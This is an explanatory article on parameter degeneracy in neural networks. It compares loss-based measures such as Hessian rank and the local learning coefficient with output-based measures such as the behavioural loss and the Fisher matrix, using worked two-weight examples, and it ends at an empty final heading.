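# Loss-based and output-based definitions of parameter degeneracy in neural networks

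## Weights, losses and outputs: the ideas needed

Parameter degeneracy is the freedom to change a neural network's weights without changing some chosen quantity, such as the network's error on its training data or the outputs it computes. Trained networks have a great deal of this freedom. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks arrive at their outputs, want to ignore weight changes that make no difference, so they need to define "no difference". Several definitions are in use, and they do not all cover the same changes. They all rest on a few ideas from machine learning and calculus, and a network with only two weights is enough to illustrate most of these ideas.

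### What a language model computes

A neural network is a function that turns input numbers into output numbers by multiplying, adding and applying some simple nonlinear operations. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers it multiplies by and adds to the inputs and intermediate results. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed while the inputs vary.

A language model takes as input text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs, for every token in its vocabulary, an estimated probability that it comes next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of four words. The network first gives "all" a score of 1.2, "the" 0.9, "your" 0.1 and "that" −0.5. The softmax operation then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which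 gives positive numbers that sum to one. In this example, the probabilities are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The output is this whole list, whichever word a program then picks from it. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, studied a small language model with 67 million weights and a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens, so each of its predictions is a list of 50,277 probabilities.

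### Cross-entropy loss

The loss is a number that measures how badly a network predicts. At one position in a text, the cross-entropy loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In the example above, the loss is −ln 0.44 ≈ 0.82 if "all" comes next and −ln 0.08 ≈ 2.53 if "that" does. A model that gave the correct token a probability of one would have a loss of zero. The model's cross-entropy loss on the whole text is the average over all positions. Training lowers this average by gradient descent. A program computes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats.

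The 67-million-weight model has a cross-entropy loss of 2.71 on text it was not trained on. With natural logarithms, that corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 15 for the correct token. A model that gave every token in the vocabulary equal probability would have a loss of 10.8.

Because the loss is an average, worse predictions on some tokens can cancel better ones on others. The loss also depends only on the probability of the correct token at each position. Suppose a change of weights swaps two of the probabilities in the textbook example, so that "the" gets 0.08 and "that" gets 0.33, while "all" stays at 0.44. The loss is still 0.82 wherever "all" is the next word.

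### KL divergence

To register a swap like that, one has to compare the two lists of probabilities in full. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Write P for the probabilities from the original network and Q for those from the changed one. Then

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) ln( P(i) / Q(i) ),

where the sum runs over every token i in the vocabulary. Take a vocabulary of two tokens, an original prediction of 0.8 and 0.2, and a changed prediction of 0.5 and 0.5. The first token contributes 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.376 and the second 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.183, for a total of about 0.19 nats (the nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Single terms can be negative, as the second one is, but the sum never is, and it equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. The swap of "the" and "that" comes to 0.35 nats.

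If the first token came next 80% of the time, a model predicting 0.5 and 0.5 would have an average cross-entropy loss 0.19 higher than a model predicting 0.8 and 0.2, and this difference is the KL divergence between their predictions. The order of the arguments matters, since exchanging P and Q gives 0.22. The formula compares one network's predictions with another's without using the correct next token, and one can compute it on any text, including text on which both networks predict badly.

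### Weight space, and a network with two weights

The 67 million weights of the small language model, listed in order, are the coordinates of a point in a 67-million-dimensional space called weight space. Every possible setting of the weights is a point in this space, and training traces a path through it. A direction in weight space specifies how to change the weights together in fixed proportions, such as raising one by two units for every unit by which another falls. Moving a distance t from weights θ in the direction v gives the weights θ + tv.

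Different points in parameter space can give the same function. The simplest case is a network that multiplies its input x by one weight, a, and the result by another, b, so that f(x) = abx. The output is 6x both when a = 2 and b = 3 and when a = 1 and b = 6. The function depends only on the product ab, and the pairs with a given product lie on a hyperbola in the plane of a and b. *On the loss landscape of the linear neural network* (2026) uses this network to build intuition for larger ones, and shows that the network's contours of equal loss are also hyperbolas.

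Give the network one training example, the input 1 with the correct answer 1, and let the loss be half the squared error, L = ½(1 − ab)². (Squared error stands in for cross-entropy here because the network outputs a plain number.) Every pair with ab = 1 has a loss of zero. Other pairs do not:

| a | b | ab | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.00005 |
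| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.21 | 0.022 |

The last two rows both start from a = b = 1 and change each weight by 0.1. Raising both weights increases the loss more than four hundred times as much as raising one and lowering the other, which barely changes it.

### The second-order expansion and the Hessian

Calculus has a general way to find such directions. Near a point x, a smooth function of one variable is approximately

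f(x + h) ≈ f(x) + f′(x)h + ½f″(x)h²,

where f′ is the slope and f″ the curvature. This is the second-order expansion. For a loss that depends on many weights, the slope becomes a list with one entry per weight, the gradient g, and the curvature becomes a square table, the Hessian H. The entry in row i and column j is the second derivative of the loss with respect to weights i and j. A small change δ in the weights then gives

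L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so only the last term is left. A step of length t in a direction v (a vector of length one) changes the loss by about ½t² vᵀHv. If Hv = 0, the predicted change is zero. Such a v is an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue zero. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix only stretches or shrinks, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix does so.

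At a minimum of the two-weight network's loss, the Hessian has rows (b², 1) and (1, a²). *Symmetries, flat minima, and the conserved quantities of gradient flow* (2022) finds that this matrix has one zero eigenvalue at every minimum. The other eigenvalue is a² + b². The paper prints twice this value, but the eigenvalues must add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, a² + b². At a = b = 1, the zero eigenvalue belongs to the direction in which one weight rises as the other falls, and the eigenvalue 2 belongs to the direction in which both rise. For the step in the last row of the table, the expansion gives a loss of 0.02, close to the true value of 0.022.

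For the row above it, the prediction is zero and the true value is 0.00005. They differ because the weights with zero loss lie on a curve, and a straight step leaves it. Along this line the loss is ½s⁴, where s is the change in each weight, and a second-order expansion omits fourth-power terms. A zero eigenvalue therefore means that the loss changes very slowly near the point, though the loss may not be constant.

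Wider networks have more freedom to change their weights without changing the output. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) treats networks with two weight matrices and no nonlinear operations, in which the output depends only on the product of the matrices. Many pairs of matrices have the same product, and once the middle layer is wide enough to represent the target, widening it further adds only flat directions to the Hessian. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, gives a simpler example in Filan's interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. If a loss has ten weights but equals x₁² + … + x₈², two weights are free and the minima form a plane. The losses of real networks seldom have this form, and singular learning theory, the branch of statistics Murfet works in, replaces the count of squares with a quantity called the local learning coefficient.

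The same expansion can be applied to the average KL divergence from the original outputs as well as to the training loss, but it then gives a different table of second derivatives, the Fisher matrix. Either table is too large to write out for a language model. For a model with 67 million weights, each would have about 4.5 quadrillion entries.

### Why interpretability researchers care

Suppose the two-weight network has a = 2 and b = 0.5 after training. The task does not explain why the first weight is four times the second. *Symmetries, flat minima, and the conserved quantities of gradient flow* shows that gradient descent with very small steps keeps a² − b² constant, so the place on the hyperbola where training stops depends on where it started. A run from other starting weights might end at a = b = 1 and compute the same function.

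Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, use this point to criticize methods that interpret the size of individual weights. Many networks contain ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Doubling the weights going into such a unit and halving those coming out doesn't change what the network computes, so a researcher can learn little from the size of either set alone. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue more broadly that degeneracy is a central problem for reverse engineering, because many weights take no part in the computation and hide the structure of those that do. They propose looking for a description of the network that stays the same under all the changes that make no difference, hoping it would be easier to understand.

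Researchers already know many of these freedoms and can correct for them. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) attributes a significant part of the redundancy in networks to symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the function unchanged, such as swapping two hidden units together with their weights. Murfet calls the generic symmetries boring because one can identify them from a network's design before any training. But he adds that different regions of weight space have further degeneracies, which reflect the kind of solution the network has found. These are harder to correct for because finding them requires examining the trained weights.

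Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues split 24 weight matrices of their small language model into 38,912 simple pieces, of which about 10,000 were used at all. They estimate that the model needed an average of 205 pieces at any one position in a text. The estimate is rough, since running the model on only the pieces marked as needed raises its cross-entropy from 2.71 to 2.94. Even so, it suggests that someone trying to explain a single prediction could ignore most of the weights if there were a sound test for which ones the prediction doesn't need.

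### Two questions

Any such test has to specify what must stay unchanged. "The same function" and "the same loss" are different conditions, although they have appeared almost interchangeably so far and the literature often treats them that way. Adam and colleagues put both in one sentence, and Murfet moves from one to the other within a single answer. In the two-weight network, ab = 0.5 and ab = 1.5 both give a loss of 0.125, but the first network halves its input and the second multiplies it by 1.5. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues did not want to count different functions as equivalent merely because their average performance is equal, so they measure the change in the outputs instead. They suggest KL divergence as the measure for language models.

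The test also has to specify the inputs on which the loss or output must stay unchanged. The fewer inputs it covers, the more weight changes pass. For example, a weight that affected only how the network handles Korean could vary freely if the test used an English corpus, but not if the corpus included Korean. *From Global to Local* (2025) separates symmetries that hold throughout weight space from degeneracies that arise only for particular data, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) notes that researchers have measured degeneracy over both a network's whole data distribution and a chosen part of it.

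*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) makes both choices explicit and uses the strictest option, which requires the same output on every possible input. A parameter change that meets this requirement also preserves the outputs on the training set, and therefore the average training loss. However, a change can preserve the average training loss while altering the training outputs, or preserve the training outputs while altering the outputs on other inputs.

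## Flatness defined by the training loss

Training lowers the loss, so the loss is the obvious quantity to use when deciding which weight changes make no difference. One can require the loss to stay exactly the same, require only that its curvature be zero, or measure how much of the nearby weight space has almost the same loss. These approaches agree in simple cases but can disagree even when a model has only two weights.

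### Equal loss and zero curvature

θ* denotes the trained weights and L the average training loss. The equal-loss set consists of all weights θ with L(θ) = L(θ*), like a contour line on a map. For the trained two-weight network, this set is the hyperbola ab = 1. The loss is constant along this curve but not along any straight line through θ*.

Nobody can map a set of equal-loss parameters in millions of dimensions, but the Hessian H of the loss offers a local test. Suppose θ* is a minimum and a smooth curve of equal loss passes through it in the direction v. The second derivative of the loss along the curve is zero. Because the gradient vanishes at θ*, that second derivative equals vᵀHv there. The Hessian at a minimum has no negative eigenvalues, so vᵀHv = 0 implies Hv = 0, which means v is an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue zero.

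The loss can have a second derivative of zero at a point without being constant around it. For example, the loss x⁴ has a second derivative of zero at x = 0, yet any change in x from 0 raises it. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2024) makes this criticism of the Hessian's rank, which is the number of its non-zero eigenvalues. The rank gives the number of degenerate directions but does not distinguish directions where the loss rises as a fourth power from directions where it never rises.

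The size of the non-zero eigenvalues is also a poor guide to degeneracy. In the two-weight network, the non-zero eigenvalue rises from 2 at a = b = 1 to 4.25 at a = 2, b = 0.5, although both settings of the weights give the same function.

### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory uses volume instead. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, take a ball around a minimum θ*, small enough that no weights in it have a lower loss. They define V(ε) as the volume of the part of the ball where the loss is less than L(θ*) + ε. (Strictly, L here is the population loss, the average over the whole distribution that the training data came from.) The mathematician Sumio Watanabe, who developed the theory, found how this volume shrinks as ε goes to zero:

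V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (ln 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, or LLC. It is a rational number, m is a whole number called the multiplicity, and c is a constant. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

ε d ln V/dε ≈ λ − (m−1)/ln(1/ε),

and the last term vanishes as ε goes to zero. So λ is the limit of ε d ln V/dε, the slope of a plot of ln V against ln ε. If m = 1, halving a small ε divides the volume by 2^λ, which means that it takes λ more bits to specify weights in the smaller region. A low λ indicates a lot of freedom to change the weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, accordingly describes λ as a measure of a network's effective local complexity.

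λ stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates, because such a change multiplies small volumes by factors between two fixed positive numbers, and such factors can't alter the exponent. In the two-weight network, λ is ½ everywhere on the hyperbola, while the eigenvalue varies.

### Why it is half the number of relevant weights

Start with one weight and the loss x². The loss is below ε when x lies between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2√ε, so λ = ½. With r relevant weights, let the loss be

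½(μ₁x₁² + … + μᵣxᵣ²),

where the μ's are positive curvatures. The region of loss below ε is now an ellipsoid whose half-axis along weight i is √(2ε/μᵢ). Its volume is proportional to the product of the half-axes, and hence to ε^(r/2). Weights that don't appear in the loss multiply V by a fixed amount, and the curvatures affect only the constant c. That leaves λ = r/2. Murfet's example of ten weights and eight squares has a coefficient of 4.

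"Relevant weights" is more precisely "relevant combinations of weights". Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give the example of the loss (u + v)². When the loss is zero, changing either weight alone raises it, but raising one and lowering the other by the same amount does not. The low-loss region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½ even though there are two weights.

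The same count applies to products of matrices. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, trained networks with 200r weights that multiply a list of 100 numbers by an r × 100 matrix and the result by a 100 × r matrix. Multiplying one matrix by any invertible r × r matrix and the other by its inverse preserves the product, so r² combinations of weights can vary freely and λ = ½(200r − r²) = 100r − 0.5r². A curve fitted to the estimated coefficients had the terms 87.3r − 0.429r², which match the theoretical shape but give somewhat lower values.

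In Lakkapragada's other test, on polynomials of degree d, the estimates fell below the expected value of about d/2, and they fell further when the inputs came from a narrower range. A likely reason is that high powers of small numbers are tiny (0.5¹⁰⁰ is below 10⁻³⁰), so the estimator counts their coefficients as free when they are only nearly free. Lakkapragada suggests instead that different polynomials coincide on a restricted range, but that can't be the reason, since two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points.

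### Where the count breaks down

The rule of one half per weight depends on the loss being quadratic in every relevant direction. The table compares five losses in two weights, x and y, each between −1 and 1. The last column gives the factor by which V shrinks when ε falls from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸.

| Loss | Half the Hessian's rank at the origin | λ at the origin | Shrinkage of V |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |
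| x² | ½ | ½ | 100 |
| x² + y⁴ | ½ | ¾ | 1,000 |
| x²y² | 0 | ½ | 55 |
| x²y⁴ | 0 | ¼ | 9.5 |

In the third row, y⁴ is below ε when |y| is below ε^(1/4), so y contributes ¼ to the coefficient. Using the Hessian would give a contribution of 0, and counting the weights that affect the loss would give ½. Both are wrong because y does affect the loss, but small changes to y raise it very little.

The fourth row describes two valleys that cross. This happens in the two-weight network if the correct answer is 0 instead of 1, because the loss is then ½a²b² and every point on either axis is a minimum. The ordinary count holds away from the origin. For example, near a = 1, b = 0, the loss is quadratic in b and flat in a. At the origin, all the second derivatives vanish, so judging by the Hessian, both weights seem free. Either weight can change alone without raising the loss, but changing both raises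 it. The region of loss below ε is a cross with arms that narrow as they extend, and λ is ½ with multiplicity 2. The extra logarithm from the multiplicity makes V shrink by a factor of 55 instead of 100.

Watanabe's general method changes coordinates until the loss is a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁)u₂^(2k₂)…, and the volume element has a factor u₁^(h₁)u₂^(h₂)…. The learning coefficient λ is the smallest value of (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ). The loss x²y⁴ needs no change of coordinates, and the ratios are ½ and ¼, so λ = ¼. For x² + y², polar coordinates turn the loss into r² and the area element into r dr dφ, so λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1.

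### What the coefficient is for

Watanabe developed the coefficient to describe Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability distribution over all possible weights and updates it on each data point. After n points, the update has multiplied the probability of weights θ by a factor proportional to e^(−nLₙ(θ)), where Lₙ is the average loss on those points. Around a minimum θ*, weights whose loss is higher by much more than 1/n contribute almost nothing. The total for the region is therefore roughly e^(−nLₙ(θ*)) V(1/n), and V(1/n) is proportional to n^(−λ) if one ignores the multiplicity. The negative logarithm of this total is the free energy of the region,

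Fₙ ≈ nLₙ(θ*) + λ ln n,

and the region with the lowest free energy ends up with most of the probability.

Suppose one region has a loss 0.01 higher than another but a coefficient lower by 10. After 1,000 data points, the higher loss adds 10 to its free energy and the lower coefficient subtracts 69, so this simpler region has the lower free energy. After about 9,100 points, the more accurate region does. By 100,000 points, the figures are 1,000 and 115. Between solutions of equal loss, only the coefficient matters, and *Patterning* (2026) relies on this to predict which of two algorithms the learner will learn.

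The coefficient λ also governs generalization, meaning performance on new data. Murfet told Filan that for large n a Bayesian learner's error exceeds its lowest possible value by about λ/n. Similarly, 2λ replaces the number of weights in the Bayesian information criterion, a standard formula for choosing between statistical models. Generalization and model selection both concern the loss, because the data affect the learner's probabilities only through Lₙ. Two functions with the same loss on the data therefore explain the data equally well.

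However, the theorems don't cover gradient descent, the method used to train networks. Lau and colleagues expect the coefficient to be useful outside the Bayesian setting, but say it is unknown whether its connection with generalization holds there. In their experiments on an image classifier with a training loss near zero in most runs, higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum were all associated with lower estimated coefficients and better test accuracy. Hoogland and colleagues tracked the estimate while training a language model with about three million weights, and used its plateaus to divide training into five stages. Most of the stages coincided with recognizable changes, such as learning which words often follow each other. In a second, smaller model, statistics of the Hessian did not show the stage boundaries clearly. The published version, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy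 and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, drops the word "drives" from the title and describes the evidence as suggestive.

A low coefficient λ doesn't imply a simple function. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a one-weight model, w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ returns its input and f₂ is a random lookup table. Near w = 0 the model computes the lookup table, and its squared error grows as w¹⁶, which gives λ = 1/16. Near w = 1 it computes the simpler function, f₁, but λ is higher, at 1/2. They admit that the example is contrived and suspect that weights in real networks behave more like source code than like a dial between two programs.

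### Different functions with the same average loss

Bushnaq and colleagues' first objection to the coefficient is that it can treat functions as equivalent merely because they perform equally well on average.

The coefficient can miss a weight that changes the network's outputs. The two-weight networks with ab = 0.5 and ab = 1.5 don't show this because, although their losses are equal, neither is at a minimum. Suppose instead that a network has one weight w and outputs cos w on one training input and sin w on another, and that the correct output for both is zero. The loss is ½(cos²w + sin²w), which is ½ for every w, so the volume V(ε) doesn't shrink with ε and the exponent is zero. By this measure the network has no relevant weights, even though moving w from 0 to 90 degrees changes the outputs from 1 and 0 to 0 and 1.

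Singular learning theory excludes such cases by assuming relatively finite variance, a condition Lau and colleagues state in an appendix. For each data point, let r be the log-probability under the optimal weights minus the log-probability under some other weights. The average of r over the true distribution is the increase in loss. The condition requires this average to be at least some positive constant times the average of r². If a weight change leaves the average loss at its minimum, the average of r² must be zero, so the change can't make some data points more probable at the expense of others.

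The assumption holds automatically if some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution exactly. The sine and cosine network has no such setting, since it can't output zero twice. A small language model surely can't reproduce the distribution of natural text exactly, so the assumption would have to hold for some other reason. Lau and colleagues write that it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for real data. The objection therefore remains unanswered for the networks that interpretability researchers most want to study, though nobody has shown that it matters much in them.

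*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) recalls that Watanabe defined the coefficient with the KL divergence from the true distribution to the network's predictions. This divergence compares the changed network with the data, not with the original network, so it doesn't measure how much the network's outputs have changed. Researchers use the loss in practice because they don't know the true distribution. The two differ only by a constant, so the divergence is constant wherever the loss is.

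Adam and colleagues sample weights with a low average training loss and record how the loss on each example varies from sample to sample. In a transformer trained on both addition and division modulo 97, the losses on two examples from the same task tended to vary together, while those on examples from different tasks were nearly independent. Weights with similar average losses can evidently have different losses on individual examples, and the pattern of these differences provides information about the network. Because the sampling allows small rises in the average loss, the experiment doesn't establish how often a lower loss on some examples exactly offsets a higher loss on others.

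### Networks that are not at a minimum

Bushnaq and colleagues also object that λ is defined only at a local minimum, whereas researchers often want to interpret networks whose training stopped before reaching one. For example, suppose a network has a single weight x and loss x², training stops at x = 0.1, and we consider the interval from 0.05 to 0.15. Every point from 0.05 to 0.1 has a loss no higher than the current one, so the volume tends to 0.05 rather than zero as ε shrinks. The formula therefore gives an exponent of zero, as if x were irrelevant, although it gives ½ at the true minimum. Using equal-loss sets doesn't solve the problem, because wherever the gradient is nonzero, the set through a point has one dimension fewer than the whole weight space, whatever the network has learned.

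(Their remaining objection, that the limit ε → 0 recognizes only exact degeneracy, is about the choice of a cut-off. The forum post *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* makes a similar complaint.)

Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that the coefficient is undefined away from a minimum, but they apply its estimator throughout training. The estimator averages the loss over weights sampled near θ*, with a penalty for moving away, and this average can be computed at any point. They report stable results when the penalty is strong enough, and they cite earlier work in which the estimator gave accurate values near a minimum and reliable ones during training. Murfet likewise told Filan that the estimate is meaningful in its own right, as a measure of how the loss changes when the weights are perturbed. He trusts its changes over time more than its absolute values, which he thinks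 are probably wrong for language models.

Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, offer a theoretical explanation for this stability. They split the distribution of text into patterns, called modes, and rank them by strength. Under assumptions about how weakly a network's gradients respond to faint modes, they prove that the estimates are insensitive to modes below a threshold strength. The estimates therefore correspond to an "effective" distribution that leaves out the faint modes. A network can be at a minimum for that distribution while still learning rare details of the full one.

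This works well for a network that has learned the main patterns and is still refining the rest. But it changes what the number means, because the sampling temperature now affects which patterns count. Since the quantity is still a loss, it also cannot distinguish between different functions with equal average loss.

Ji and colleagues studied Pythia-1B, a larger open language model with about a billion weights, at 154 points in its training. With the standard penalty, the sampler moved each weight by several times its own magnitude and changed the model's predictions. A penalty strong enough to prevent this produced an estimate that reflected only the penalty. At this scale, a stable estimate from the standard method may therefore not describe the neighbourhood of the trained weights.

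Ji and colleagues therefore replaced the training loss with the KL divergence from the model's own original predictions. This divergence is never negative and is zero at the original weights, so those weights are an exact minimum even if the network predicts the data badly. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) makes the same substitution to study networks far from any minimum of the training loss without adding a penalty to keep the samples close to the original weights.

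## Flatness defined by change in the outputs

In 2024, Bushnaq and colleagues proposed comparing a changed network with the original one, as Ji and colleagues later did, and named this comparison the behavioural loss. It gives flatness a second meaning, in which a direction is output-flat if the outputs on stated inputs do not change along it, or change by less than a stated cut-off, whatever happens to the training loss.

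### The behavioural loss

Let θ* be the original weights, θ the changed ones, and f_θ(x) the list of outputs on an input x. For a dataset of n inputs, the behavioural loss is

B(θ) = (1/n) Σ ‖f_θ(x) − f_θ*(x)‖²,

where the sum runs over the inputs and ‖·‖² adds up the squared differences between the two lists. Bushnaq and colleagues use the training set as the dataset. They call the squared error an arbitrary choice, since any measure will do if it is never negative and equals zero only when the outputs agree on every input in the dataset. With KL divergence, their suggestion for language models, the behavioural loss is the average of D(P‖Q) over positions in a text, where P is the original network's prediction and Q the changed network's.

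The behavioural loss deals with the paper's first objection to the training loss, that different functions can have the same average loss. It averages non-negative numbers, so it is zero only if each of them is zero, and changes on different inputs can't cancel out. The network with outputs cos w and sin w had a training loss of ½ at every w. Suppose training left it at w = 0, with outputs 1 and 0. The behavioural loss at any other w is then ½((cos w − 1)² + sin²w) = 1 − cos w. It rises to 1 at 90 degrees and returns to zero only after a full turn. Near w = 0 it grows as w²/2, so its learning coefficient is ½ and the weight counts as relevant.

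Their second objection was that training may stop short of a minimum, as it did at x = 0.1 in the earlier example with the loss x². If the network outputs x, its behavioural loss is (x − 0.1)². This has its minimum at x = 0.1, so the exponent is ½, as it should be. For any network, the behavioural loss B has a minimum at θ*, where training stopped, because B is zero there and never negative.

With KL divergence there is a further gain. The condition of relatively finite variance now holds automatically, because the target is the original network's own predictions and θ* reproduces them exactly. The price is that Watanabe's results now describe a Bayesian learner whose data come from the original network instead of from the world. They no longer explain why training on real data would favour one solution over another. For counting the weights that matter to a given function, which is what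 Bushnaq and colleagues want from the coefficient, that is no great loss. (They call twice the coefficient, at a chosen cut-off, the effective parameter count.)

### Behavioural gradients

At θ* the behavioural loss and its gradient are both zero, so for small changes the curvature decides everything. Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, derive it in two steps, after putting a factor of ½ in front of the loss. Let J(x) be the table of first derivatives of the outputs on x, with a row for each output and a column for each weight. Differentiating once gives

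∇B = (1/n) Σ J(x)ᵀ(f_θ(x) − f_θ*(x)),

and differentiating again, by the product rule,

∇²B = (1/n) Σ [ J(x)ᵀJ(x) + Σₖ (f_θ(x) − f_θ*(x))ₖ ∇²fₖ(x) ].

The second term contains the difference between the new and the old outputs. At θ = θ* that difference is zero on every input, and what remains is

H_B = (1/n) Σ J(x)ᵀJ(x) = (1/n) Σₓ Σₖ gₖ(x)gₖ(x)ᵀ,

where gₖ(x) is the gradient of output k on input x. (Bushnaq and colleagues print the same matrix for their loss without the ½, where it should be twice as large.)

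For a direction v, vᵀH_B v is the average over inputs of Σₖ (gₖ(x)·v)², where gₖ(x)·v is the rate at which output k changes as the weights move along v. The curvature along v is therefore zero only if no output on any input changes to first order. In the two-weight network with input 1, the gradient of the output ab is (b, a), and H_B has rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²). Away from the origin, its eigenvalues are zero, in the direction (a, −b), and a² + b². At the origin, both eigenvalues are zero. These results hold whether or not training has finished. For example, at a = 1, b = 0.5, the product is only half of the correct answer, but raising a by two units for each unit by which b falls still leaves the output unchanged to first order.

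The idea of studying the gradients of the outputs, rather than the gradient of the loss, is older than the term "behavioural loss". *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, a 2022 forum post, considers a network with N weights and a single number as output, trained on k inputs. Holding the output fixed on one input confines the weights to a surface of N − 1 dimensions. The gradient of that output, called the "behavioral gradient" in the post, is perpendicular to the surface. Holding the outputs fixed on all k inputs usually leaves N − k dimensions. It can leave more only if the behavioural gradients are linearly dependent, meaning that one is a combination of the others.

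A linear model with three weights makes this easy to check, because the gradient of its output is the input itself. The inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) fix two weights and leave one free. The inputs (1, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 0) have parallel gradients, so they leave two free. A reader pointed out in the comments that the general result is a standard consequence of the implicit function theorem, and the author didn't claim otherwise. The post adds an explanation of why gradients might be dependent in trained networks. If two inputs produce identical activations at some layer, the network has discarded whatever distinguished them, and their gradients with respect to all later weights are the same. The author also hoped that the number of free dimensions would predict which solution training finds. It did not seem to in networks with about 20 weights and four data points, and the author was confused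 about why.

Dependent gradients don't guarantee that the weights can move without changing the outputs, as an edge case in the post shows. The example has three weights and two outputs, which are the squared distances from the weights to the points (−1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0). At the origin the gradients are (2, 0, 0) and (−2, 0, 0), so H_B is zero in two directions. Yet no other point has the same pair of distances. A step of s along the second axis raises both outputs by s² and the behavioural loss, with its factor of ½, by ½s⁴. Replacing the training loss with the behavioural loss doesn't fix this weakness, which comes from the second-order expansion.

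Zero curvature can also come from having too few inputs. The rank of H_B can't exceed the number of gradients, which is the number of inputs times the number of outputs. Matveev and colleagues computed the matrix for classifiers of handwritten digits with 10,000 images and ten outputs, which gives 100,000 gradients. Their widest classifier has 152,970 weights, so at least 52,970 directions must have zero curvature regardless of what the network learned.

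The curvature also gives little information about distant weights. In another experiment, Matveev and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a fixed one. They then kept only the part of the trained weights that lay along the k directions of greatest curvature and compared the actual behavioural loss with the second-order prediction. The prediction was too high when k was small and had the right order of magnitude around the k at which performance became acceptable. When k was large, it was too low in the networks wider than the one they imitated. H_B is a reasonable guide to which small changes matter, but it is less reliable for large changes such as deleting much of a network.

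### The Fisher matrix

When the behavioural loss is a KL divergence, its Hessian at θ* is a matrix that statisticians have used for a century, the Fisher information matrix. The proof is short, and *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) sets it out line by line. Write p*(i) for the original probability of token i on some input and p(i) for its probability under the changed weights θ. The divergence is

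D = Σ p*(i) ln p*(i) − Σ p*(i) ln p(i).

The first sum does not depend on θ. For the second, the rules of calculus give

−∇² ln p(i) = (∇ ln p(i))(∇ ln p(i))ᵀ − ∇²p(i)/p(i).

Now multiply by p*(i), add over all tokens, and set θ = θ*, so that p = p*. The probabilities cancel in the last term, which becomes −Σ ∇²p(i). Since the p(i) always add up to one, their second derivatives add up to zero and the term disappears. The result, averaged over the inputs, is

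F = Σ p*(i) (∇ ln p(i))(∇ ln p(i))ᵀ.

Like H_B, F is a sum of gradients multiplied by themselves, so contributions from different inputs can't cancel. For a small change δ in the weights, the average KL divergence is about ½δᵀFδ.

F does not depend on the correct answers, because the weights p*(i) are the network's own probabilities. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) notes that the equality may seem counterintuitive, and that the extra term cancels only on average over the model's own distribution. Many programs instead use the tokens in the training data, because that is simpler to code. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, warns that this "empirical Fisher" is a different matrix and a considerably worse measure of curvature. He is writing about training, where F measures the size of a step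 by how much it changes the predictions rather than by how far the weights move.

Martens also factors the matrix into a part that describes the network and a part that describes the softmax, and this makes the relation to squared error easy to see. Suppose that moving along v changes the score of token i at the rate uᵢ. Squared error on the scores gives the curvature Σ uᵢ². For KL divergence it works out to

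vᵀFv = Σ p*(i)(uᵢ − ū)², with ū = Σ p*(j)uⱼ,

again averaged over inputs. This is the variance of the changes in score, with each token weighted by its probability. Bushnaq and colleagues remark in a footnote that KL divergence would weight the outputs differently but leave their analysis largely the same. That is fair for their purpose, which is to find linear dependence among gradients. It matters more when someone wants to know how large a change is.

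The two measures coincide for networks that output plain numbers. *First-order and second-order variants of the gradient descent in a unified framework* (2018) notes that the KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same variance β² is the squared distance between their means divided by 2β². Treating each output as the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1 therefore makes half the squared error equal to the KL divergence, and H_B equal to the Fisher matrix. Matveev and colleagues use this argument to connect their matrix with statistics.

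### Choosing a divergence

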